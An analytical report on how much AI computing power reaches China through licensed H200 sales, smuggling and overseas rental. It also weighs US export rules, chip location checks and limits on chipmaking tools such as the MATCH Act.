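Since late 2025, China's government has done more than Washington to keep the H200 out of China. It had already banned imports of the H20 and another reduced-performance Nvidia chip, the RTX 6000D, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. When Washington opened the way for the H200 in January 2026, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that the chip could not enter, and officials told technology companies not to buy it "unless necessary", according to CNAS. Business Recorder's *China drafting purchase rules for Nvidia H200 chips, Nikkei Asia reports*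 (2026) describes plans to limit how many foreign AI chips companies could buy in total.

By May, Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that each purchase also needed approval from China's National Development and Reform Commission, and few got it. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees US export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

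ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the weeks before 19 August, the first sizeable deliveries, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. Beijing wants the companies to keep most of the chips outside the mainland and has pointed them to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run the chips. Nvidia was left with about 500,000 H200s that it had built largely for Chinese customers.

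About 20,000 H200s had therefore reached the mainland by mid-August, about 2 percent of what the American cap allows. If all ten licensed companies later received 10,000 each, the total would still be about a ninth of the cap. As long as Beijing's limit is tighter, restoring the American ban on H200s would take very little computing power away from Chinese labs, but it would remove Beijing's option to let more in if domestic chips fall short. Chips that Chinese companies keep abroad may also still be useful to them, depending on the rules for remote use.

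### What unrestricted sales would add

CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, 85 percent of them to American customers. The January rule lets China buy at most half the number sold to American customers, or 850,000, and AMD's comparable chip raises the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. If Washington also approved every other chip that the rule covers, the total would be 2.3 million. CNAS expected Chinese factories to make only 390,000 in 2026. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so H200-equivalents and H100-equivalents are interchangeable here. IFP (2026) estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips, about four times as many as it expected China to make.

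IFP's earlier report modelled sales with no cap. It compared the computing power each country would gain from chips produced in 2026, leaving out what they already had. In the model, China spends as much as it would have spent on Blackwell chips but gets 70 percent as much computing power. The Chinese government adds subsidies of up to $15 billion, and American sales don't reduce Chinese production. In some scenarios, making H200s for China also uses up memory and factory capacity that would have gone into Blackwells for American customers.

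The results depend on whether American labs can use 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips support but the H200 doesn't. On Blackwell, it is up to three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic but less precise. Using a single measure of performance, IFP had also modelled sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip with about half the performance of the B300.

| Sales to China in 2026 | American advantage in new computing power |
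|---|---|
| None, and no smuggling | 21 times (8-bit) or 49 times (4-bit) |
| Unlimited H200s, 8-bit | 4.0 to 1.3 times, depending on Chinese demand |
| Unlimited H200s, 4-bit | 6.7 to 2.1 times |
| B30A, cautious scenario | Just under 4 times, down from 31 |
| B30A and similar American chips, most aggressive scenario | China ahead by 1.1 times |

IFP's assumption about demand has already failed for the H200. IFP expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers of the chip because Beijing had not restricted it, but Beijing did so within weeks. IFP also assumed that sales would add to Chinese production rather than replace it, which looks sounder because Chinese factories can't meet domestic demand.

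The formula for effective compute converts the capped sales into months, assuming 12-fold growth a year. Adding 890,000 H100-equivalents to the roughly 1.1 million that Chinese companies own would multiply their stock by 1.8, a gain of just under three months. The gain falls to just over one month against ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million, which includes rented and smuggled chips. But if a quarter of the new chips went into dedicated training clusters, the pool that ChinaTalk estimates at 128,000 would grow to 2.7 times its size, a gain of about five months. The 20,000 chips delivered by August add under three days when compared with the chips China owns, or three weeks when compared with the training pool, if both companies used all of them for training.

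Blackwell sales would be worth more to Chinese labs than H200 sales, and Beijing might not refuse them. An H200 has only about a third more processing power than Huawei's 910C, so a Chinese lab loses much less by turning it down than it would by turning down a B30A, which is a Blackwell chip. IFP estimates that a training cluster of B30As would cost just 20 percent more than an equally powerful one built from B300s, compared with 50 percent more for H200s. The limit on Blackwell sales is therefore the American limit that still clearly takes computing power away from China.

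## How many restricted chips does China get through smuggling and overseas rental?

Chinese labs use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, although Nvidia needs a licence to sell them to China and Washington nearly always refuses one. In November, researchers found traces of these chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such traces can't show where the chips were. Smugglers took some to China, in breach of American export law. Chinese companies rent others over the internet from data centres abroad, which was generally legal until 19 November 2026.

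### How smugglers get chips into China

Smuggling usually starts with a buyer outside China that Nvidia or a server maker is willing to supply. After the buyer takes delivery, brokers send the servers on to China. The buyer is typically a little-known company that orders far more chips than it has a clear use for (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace three likely routes: purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and an importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips.

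Selling restricted chips is legal once they are in China, so dealers advertise them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors were on online marketplaces, and the New York Times found a similar number, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

In the largest prosecution, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro was charged in March 2026 with smuggling servers to China. OBON, a Bangkok company, reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of them. Grunewald points out that these servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025, but they allege that most of the other servers went there too.

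| Alleged case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | About 80,000 | About 141,000 | Criminal charges |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | About 111,000 | Under investigation; the company denies smuggling |
| Aperia | About 10,000 | About 10,000 | Chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| All cases in Epoch AI's list | About 157,000 | About 282,000 | |

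Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine tenths of the H100-equivalents in the list, and no court has ruled on either case.

Restricted chips have also turned up at well-known Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reports that illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs were found in the network of state-owned China Telecom. Chinese financing filings describe Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

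### Estimates up to the end of 2025

In the best-known early estimate, Grunewald and a co-author put the number of chips smuggled to China in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central figure of about 140,000 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025).

Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. The first scales up the number of chips in known cases to account for undetected ones, and gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter of diverted chips are detected, which would mean four diverted chips for every known one. But the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent, and some of the allegations may be false or exaggerated.

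The other method starts with sales by dealers in China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. As a rough illustration, if 75 dealers each sold 1,600 chips, they would sell 120,000 in total. After adding 2025 and the chips that bypass dealers, this method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
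|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI, both methods combined | To end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

These estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS. Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents is higher mainly because it assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. The Supermicro indictment and reporting from Chinese dealers are both evidence that Blackwells made up a large share.

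Smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's stock of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's central estimate, so Nvidia is nearly right to call smuggling "a drop in the bucket" on a global scale. But they make up roughly a third of China's computing power.

### SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.5 gigawatts

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that tracks the production and destination of AI chips, gives a larger estimate. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), dated 12 November, says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The figure excludes chips that Nvidia designed to fit the rules, such as the H20. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeated the figure on 4 December and included some of the trade data behind it.

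By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge an innocent explanation for the gap. China records where a product was made, whereas Taiwan records where it sent the product. If a server made in Taiwan goes to Malaysia and then to China, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, while Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. Ordinary servers, which need no licence, can take this route too, so the gap shows only that the servers travelled through another country.

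The prices are better evidence. The Malaysian and Indonesian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, and a unit at that price must be a whole server with expensive AI chips. The Supermicro allegations imply about $31,000 per chip, or $250,000 for a server with eight, and about half of the chips in that case were older than Blackwell. Ordinary servers pull the average down, so few of the units can be ordinary servers. If an AI server cost $500,000 and an ordinary one $10,000 (both invented prices), an average of $400,000 would mean that about four in five units were AI servers.

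An expensive server may stay in Malaysia, where a local data centre can use it legally. A high price therefore proves smuggling only for servers that Chinese customs recorded as arriving. Nanos and colleagues report that many of the servers are direct imports into China at prices typical of AI servers. They put the value of these imports at $11 billion or more in 2026.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. This gap is harder to attribute to legal trade. If China records where servers were made, its figure for Malaysia would exclude Taiwanese servers that passed through the country. Servers assembled in Malaysia and sent through a third country could still account for some of the gap.

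Trade data covers only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. $11 billion buys 27,500 servers at $400,000 each, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight. Those chips would use about 0.44 gigawatts at two kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and its cooling. The remainder depends on SemiAnalysis's private data. The firm believes re-exports from the United States are the largest source.

SemiAnalysis infers smuggling partly from the fact that factories ship far more chips than it can find in data centres outside China. This method could overstate smuggling, because some of the missing chips may be in warehouses until a building or power connection is ready.

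### What 1.5 gigawatts means in chips

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts 1.5 gigawatts into up to 1.5 million chips. That is one kilowatt per chip, roughly what a B200 uses on its own, which leaves no power for the rest of the server or for cooling. The table accounts for both by assuming that an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts in total and a B200 needs 2.

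| Chips running on the 1.5 gigawatts | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H100s only | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| Half the power for each type | 0.9 million | 1.5 million |
| B200s only | 0.75 million | 1.9 million |

If SemiAnalysis counted only the power of the chips themselves, all these numbers would be too low.

SemiAnalysis doesn't date its figure, but it is almost certainly a running total rather than a yearly flow. At the average price Megaspeed paid, about $34,000 a chip, 0.9 million chips would cost about $31 billion, nearly three times the $11 billion trade that SemiAnalysis identified for 2026. A running total also fits better with Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025. Adding about 550,000 for the $11 billion of servers in 2026 gives 1.2 million, near the bottom of the range in the table. A total of 1.2 million by late 2026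 therefore seems reasonable, while 1.9 million would require a lot of smuggling for which there is no public evidence.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese lab that rents a cluster abroad uploads its data and code, runs the job and downloads the finished weights, so the chips never enter China. Before November 2026, this was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China.

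Megaspeed, a Singaporean company founded in 2023, became the best-known company renting chips overseas to Chinese customers. By November 2025 it had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. It put servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Nvidia made it a Cloud Partner, a public mark of approval.

There are reasons to doubt that Megaspeed was independent of China. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited its Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of its directors lived in China. If a Chinese company had controlled Megaspeed, exporters would have needed a licence to supply it.

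Some of Megaspeed's chips may also have gone to China. In late 2025 Nvidia checked the company's sites at the American government's request and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. Nvidia told American officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The later count weakens the case against the company, though it shows only where the chips were when Nvidia visited.

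The Information reported a much larger flow, according to Grunewald. Two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, said she had helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. It isn't clear how many of these chips were Megaspeed's. For comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new American licences.

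Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. This roughly agrees with ChinaTalk's figures for the end of 2025, in which rented chips alone come to about a million H100-equivalents. Rental was therefore probably the bigger source at that time, but there is less public evidence about its size because legal rentals don't lead to indictments.

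The US government was slow to act on overseas chip rental. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an American agency was still mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. Kimi K3 had just drawn attention to the practice.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere abroad, that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Officials review applications case by case.

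According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H100s. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule just by splitting a cluster between buildings.

A cluster of 750 H100s would need about 11 years for a training run of 10^26 operations, but it could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. Small clusters would also be useful for experiments and for generating text in reinforcement learning, which needs much less communication between chips than pretraining does. A lab could rent several clusters just below the threshold from unconnected operators.

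The rule covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A change of use counts as a transfer. If a data centre starts renting a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies years after it bought its chips, its operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. The rule also covers foreign-made products that contain American chips, because the usual exemption for small amounts of American content doesn't apply.

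Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenants are. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way may qualify for a 30-day exemption. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls themselves.

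Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, need no licence. Their operators must still meet reporting and due-diligence conditions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The exemption could be a weak point because a company such as ByteDance needs both recommender systems and language models, and the same chips can recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night.

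Data centres in the United States are a larger gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build one there and use it from abroad. A week before the rule took effect, senators wrote to the Commerce Department about the problem of Chinese companies' American subsidiaries.

The Commerce Department may not be eager to enforce the rule. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), its Bureau of Industry and Security describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. McGuire took this as a sign that Commerce had resisted publishing it, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

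### Early effects

Suppliers and lenders reacted within about two weeks. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Chosun Biz report that Nanos and colleagues cite. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused lending to related projects.

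These reports are second-hand, but they suggest the rule affects many customers besides Chinese tenants. A Malaysian hospital or bank that wants AI servers now also has to wait. Some of the stoppage may be temporary, since companies often halt everything while their lawyers review a new rule.

Patel and colleagues argue that restricting rental is a mistake. They say that while Chinese labs rent chips abroad, American companies earn the profits, the United States can watch what the labs do and cut them off almost instantly, and the labs have less reason to switch to Chinese chips. This is a good argument for preferring rental to smuggling or direct sales, but a weaker one for preferring it to no access at all, because being able to cut a lab off doesn't slow the lab until someone does it. Whether restricting rental is worthwhile depends largely on how many of the lost rentals smugglers can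 replace.

### Counting chips and checking where they are

Jensen Huang, who had insisted for years that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November during an investigation into his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. By early December he had faced a congressional hearing, which Nanos and colleagues take as evidence of real concern about smuggling and rental. Huang has said that Nvidia "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. Even an honest count by the seller does little to prevent smuggling, because the chips can be moved the next day.

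The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. One method is to measure how long a chip takes to respond to a signed request from a trusted server nearby. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and must go both ways, so each millisecond of delay means at most 100 kilometres of distance. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometres away. Southern China is about 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so a response from there would take at least 19 milliseconds, which a smuggler could lengthen but not shorten.

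Such checks would expose missing chips within days instead of months, if the chips' security held. They wouldn't bring the chips back, and they couldn't detect chips that lack the feature unless a software update could add it. They also wouldn't reveal who is using a chip, so they wouldn't help prevent rental.

The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would cover rental directly by extending export law to the remote use of controlled chips. This would give the policy a firmer legal basis. Morrison Foerster says some of the November rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals are contestable.

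### How quickly the leaks reopen

Smugglers responded to the last big change in the chip rules within three months. After Washington began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, they brought over $1 billion worth of chips into China by July, according to a Financial Times investigation. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. At that pace, replacing a million rented H100-equivalents would take nearly six years. The pace in 2026 looks faster, at $11 billion of servers in a year, or about 550,000 H100-equivalents. Even if smugglers doubled that trade and sent all the extra chips to former renters, replacing the million would take about two years.

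Moving rental to another country would not avoid the licence requirement for serving Chinese tenants, which applies worldwide. Rental would have to continue through tenants that hide who they work for, much as Chinese labs use resellers to reach American models. Large clusters are harder to hide than accounts, because someone has to finance them, supply their electricity and explain their purpose.

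Investigators work more slowly than smugglers. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but Nvidia kept selling to the company until June 2025. The rule on rental came 17 months later.

Enforcement also reduces sales. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use computing power over time. This shift makes the controls depend more on compliance. Officials and data centre operators have to keep checking tenants for as long as the chips are useful.

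If the rule removed all the rented chips in ChinaTalk's estimate, Chinese companies' computing power would fall from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, this would delay the companies by about two months. If half the rentals continued in secret or were replaced by smuggled chips, the delay would be about one month. Removing smuggled chips instead would also delay the companies by about one month, according to either ChinaTalk's estimate or Epoch AI's.

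Frontier labs could lose more than these averages suggest, because large rented clusters suit training especially well. Nvidia first located 86,000 chips at Megaspeed. Even if each counts as only one H100, they equal two thirds of the 128,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese training requires. If a lab got half of its training compute from rented clusters, losing them would set it back by more than three months.

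## What do limits on fab tools do to China's chipmaking?

If Washington shut down both smuggling and overseas rental, Chinese labs would have to rely on chips made in China, mostly Huawei designs that SMIC manufactures. Limits on fab tools make those chips weaker and could also reduce how many SMIC can make. So far, the limits have affected the chips' quality much more than their number.

### Printing fine lines without EUV

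The narrowest line a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and k depends on the process and can't go much below 0.28. The best DUV machines are called immersion machines because they keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer. They have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, so their narrowest line is about 40 nanometres wide. An EUV machine with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33 gets down to about 11.

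Lines need gaps of about their own width, so one DUV exposure can print a line every 80 nanometres. The tightest wiring in a 7-nanometre-class chip has a line about every 40 nanometres, so SMIC has to make such a layer in stages. It can print every second line, etch those into the wafer, and print the lines in between with another exposure. Or it can print a line, deposit a thin film on both its sides and etch away the original, leaving two lines in place of one. The second method takes fewer exposures but more deposition and etching, and the fab still needs extra exposures to cut the lines to length. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018, without EUV, but finer chips need more stages.

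The extra passes reduce the number of wafers a fab can finish and the share of its chips that work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten layers each need either one EUV pass or four DUV passes, and that each pass leaves a chip undamaged 99.5 percent of the time. Then 95 percent of the chips still work after 10 EUV passes, compared with 82 percent after 40 DUV passes. DUV machines are cheaper than EUV machines and faster per pass, which offsets part of these losses.

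Much of the damage comes from poor alignment. When two exposures form one layer, the second has to land within a few nanometres of the first, or wires that should be separate will touch. Newer DUV machines align better than older ones with the same wavelength and lens, so export rules treat them more strictly. An older machine can still do the work, but with more waste. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) consider ASML's older NXT:1980 fully capable of making 7-nanometre-class chips, and probably finer ones if someone subsidises the cost.

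### What half the density costs

SMIC's best mass-production process, N+3, is about half as dense as TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until 2030. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be only about 20 percent denser than N+3, while TSMC plans a 1.6-nanometre-class process by 2028 and a 1.4-nanometre-class one by 2029.

Huawei nevertheless plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. If the N+4 process improves performance by a factor of 1.2, the remaining factor of about 3.3 has to come from elsewhere, mostly from putting more silicon into each package. If performance grew in proportion to silicon area, a package that now has two logic dies would need about seven of the same size. One bad connection can ruin a package, so putting more silicon in each one means losing more silicon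 when a package fails.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit in more transistors without printing finer lines. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman chips should have stacked logic in 2028, on TSMC's denser process. Epoch AI calculates that Feynman will fit over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, nearly four times as many as a chip made on N+4. Stacking can also reduce yield. If 45 percent of the dies in each layer work and Huawei bonds the layers before testing them, only 20 percent of the stacks will work. Testing first would avoid most of that loss but make assembly harder.

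If the lack of EUV halves the computing power of every Chinese-made chip, Chinese labs using only those chips would be delayed by 3.3 months, with effective compute growing 12-fold a year. But by ChinaTalk's count, about two thirds of the computing power available to them at the end of 2025 came from foreign chips, so the delay so far is probably shorter. It will grow if Chinese labs come to depend more on Huawei.

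### Why Huawei shrank its dies

The yield formula from the first section shows how much Huawei gained by cutting its logic dies from about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C to about 400 in the Ascend 950. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for 106 of the larger dies or 177 of the smaller ones if no space is lost at the edge. SMIC doesn't publish its defect density, so the table uses several possible values.

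| Defects per square centimetre | Yield, 665 mm² | Working dies per wafer, 665 mm² | Yield, 400 mm² | Working dies per wafer, 400 mm² | Gain in working silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 55 | 67% | 118 | 1.3 times |
| 0.2 | 26% | 28 | 45% | 79 | 1.7 times |
| 0.3 | 14% | 14 | 30% | 53 | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 4% | 4 | 14% | 24 | 3.8 times |

Huawei gains more from smaller dies when the manufacturing process is worse. This fits the timing of the change, since the 950 depends much more on SMIC than the 910C did. Patel and colleagues give no figure for the yields of SMIC's 7-nanometre-class processes, but call them poor and blame export controls, the immaturity of the processes and the size of the Ascend dies.

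Low density makes the yield problem worse, because the same design needs more silicon. A design that takes up 400 square millimetres at TSMC would take up about 790 at SMIC. Even if both companies had 0.2 defects per square centimetre, TSMC would get 79 working dies from a wafer and SMIC only 18. The true difference could be smaller, because designers can split a large chip into several dies or include spare circuits to replace faulty ones. It could also be larger, because SMIC probably has more defects.

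### How many wafers SMIC can process

Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or finer by the end of that year. They forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the estimate conservative. Huawei is also building its own fabs, which could together overtake SMIC, according to some reports. The tool controls have therefore not stopped China's advanced chipmaking from growing quickly.

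AI chips need only a small part of this capacity. A million chips with two 400-square-millimetre dies each require two million working dies. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, making them takes about 25,000 wafers, or 5 percent of a year's output at the late-2025 rate. At 0.5 defects, it takes about 84,000 wafers, or 15 percent. Patel and colleagues similarly conclude that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. But SMIC also makes phone processors, which are smaller and therefore more profitable at low yields.

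A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output more than SMIC's capacity does. This makes the weakness of each chip matter more, because Huawei can't compensate for weaker logic dies by making more chips than it has memory for.

### How China kept buying tools

Chinese chipmakers usually knew that new controls were coming because Washington announced them on a fairly predictable schedule. The Netherlands and Japan often followed about six months later or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese companies placed rush orders for years' worth of equipment with Japanese suppliers, which charged extra for fast delivery. Many important suppliers got well over 40 percent of their revenue from China at the time. CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips, stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected Washington to put it on the Entity List, but it avoided being listed.

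Huawei spent $7.3 billion on fab tools in 2024, 27 percent more than the year before. According to Patel and colleagues, it had bought almost none in 2022 and was now the world's fourth-largest customer. It installed some of the tools in its own fabs and took others apart to copy them.

China could keep buying because many of the controls apply to particular fabs rather than the whole country. A DUV machine that makes 28-nanometre chips for cars can, with enough passes, also make 7-nanometre chips for data centres, so an exporter has to rely on what the customer says about how it will be used. TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review* notes that Chinese companies can install equipment at mature fabs, which make older chips and which the rules don't directly control. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan also have different equipment lists and different definitions of a restricted customer.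 ASML's NXT:1980 machines could still go to China in 2025, even to some SMIC sites. Patel and colleagues add that the Dutch and Japanese rules didn't match the American ones on re-exports, so a restricted tool could reach China through a third country.

Officials also have to assess each subsidiary or affiliate of a listed company separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. A chipmaker can set up a new company faster than officials can investigate it.

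American suppliers also still do a lot of business in China legally. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together made $19 billion there in 2025, although direct shipments from the United States fell by 34 percent. They may have supplied more of their Chinese customers from factories in other countries. ASML got nearly a third of its revenue from China that year and expects about a fifth in 2026.

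A rule covering all of China would be much easier to enforce, because a customs officer would need to know only what the machine is and where it's going. McGuire and other supporters of stricter controls favour such rules for this reason. But toolmakers would also lose sales to Chinese fabs that make ordinary chips.

### What the MATCH Act would change

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would press the Netherlands and Japan to copy the American tool controls and would put many of those controls into law. If the two countries missed a deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines under the foreign direct product rule. The bill has become milder since it was introduced.

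The original *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covered every DUV immersion machine, regardless of how accurately it aligned, and required officials to refuse all licences for servicing restricted fabs. Its sponsors circulated a softer draft on 16 April, which dropped a country-wide ban on cryogenic etching machines (which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures). In June Michael Baumgartner, the bill's main sponsor in the House, offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Baumgartner, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The last column of the table follows Faisal's account of the deal that Senate and House leaders reached in early December.

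| Provision | Original bill | June version | December deal, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match American rules | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | Not reported |
| Sales to restricted fabs | Denied | Presumption of denial | Restricted |
| Servicing of restricted fabs | Denied | Licence required | American permission required |
| Companies covered whatever they make | SMIC, CXMT, the memory maker YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and all Chinese toolmakers | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC if American controls already applied to them, and all Chinese toolmakers | Not reported |
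| Expiry | After five years | After five years | Not reported |

The June version no longer names Huawei, so it would cover a Huawei fab only if officials could show that the fab makes advanced chips or belongs to a toolmaker. That brings back some of the difficulty the bill was meant to remove. Both versions exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China.

The servicing clause is the biggest concession. The June version requires a licence but doesn't directly require officials to refuse it. Officials are to certify every year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", which could mean the presumption of denial that applies to sales, or only that allies use the same standard as the United States. A reluctant Commerce Department could use the second, weaker reading. Congress has tried to limit such discretion elsewhere. A committee text of 22 April, published by the U.S.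 House of Representatives (2026), would make officials justify leaving any listed machine or company off their list.

The waiting period would give Chinese fabs another chance to stockpile, a risk the bill mentions in its clause on extensions. Chinese buyers could order a lot of equipment in 150 days, although ASML and Tokyo Electron might not be able to build it in time.

The bill may be delayed into 2027 because of objections to its breadth. Senator Ruben Gallego wants changes first, according to IO+, though he expects enough support to keep restricting chip technology. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned to lobby against the bill in Washington. A Dutch spokesperson called measures that reach into other countries "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). The Dutch toolmaker ASML could lose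 up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

Allies have refused to follow American controls before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk considers the MATCH Act less likely to cause such a breach, because Europe saw the pipeline as vital to its energy supply, whereas the bill threatens only the income of a few companies. The Dutch and Japanese governments have also tacitly accepted some American enforcement against smuggled tools.

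### Would Chinese fabs stop without foreign engineers?

The experts cited by ChinaTalk expect a servicing ban to stop the machines within a year, but FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports such a ban and the MATCH Act, claims only that ending service and tightening sales could make Huawei's DUV machines obsolete "within a few years".

Advanced Chinese fabs have worked without engineers from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA since October 2022. SMIC's advanced capacity has grown considerably since then, so losing the manufacturer's engineers doesn't stop every kind of machine within a year. But SMIC could replace American etching and deposition machines with Japanese or Chinese ones, while it has no such replacement for ASML's lithography machines. The loss of American support is therefore weaker evidence of what would happen if ASML left.

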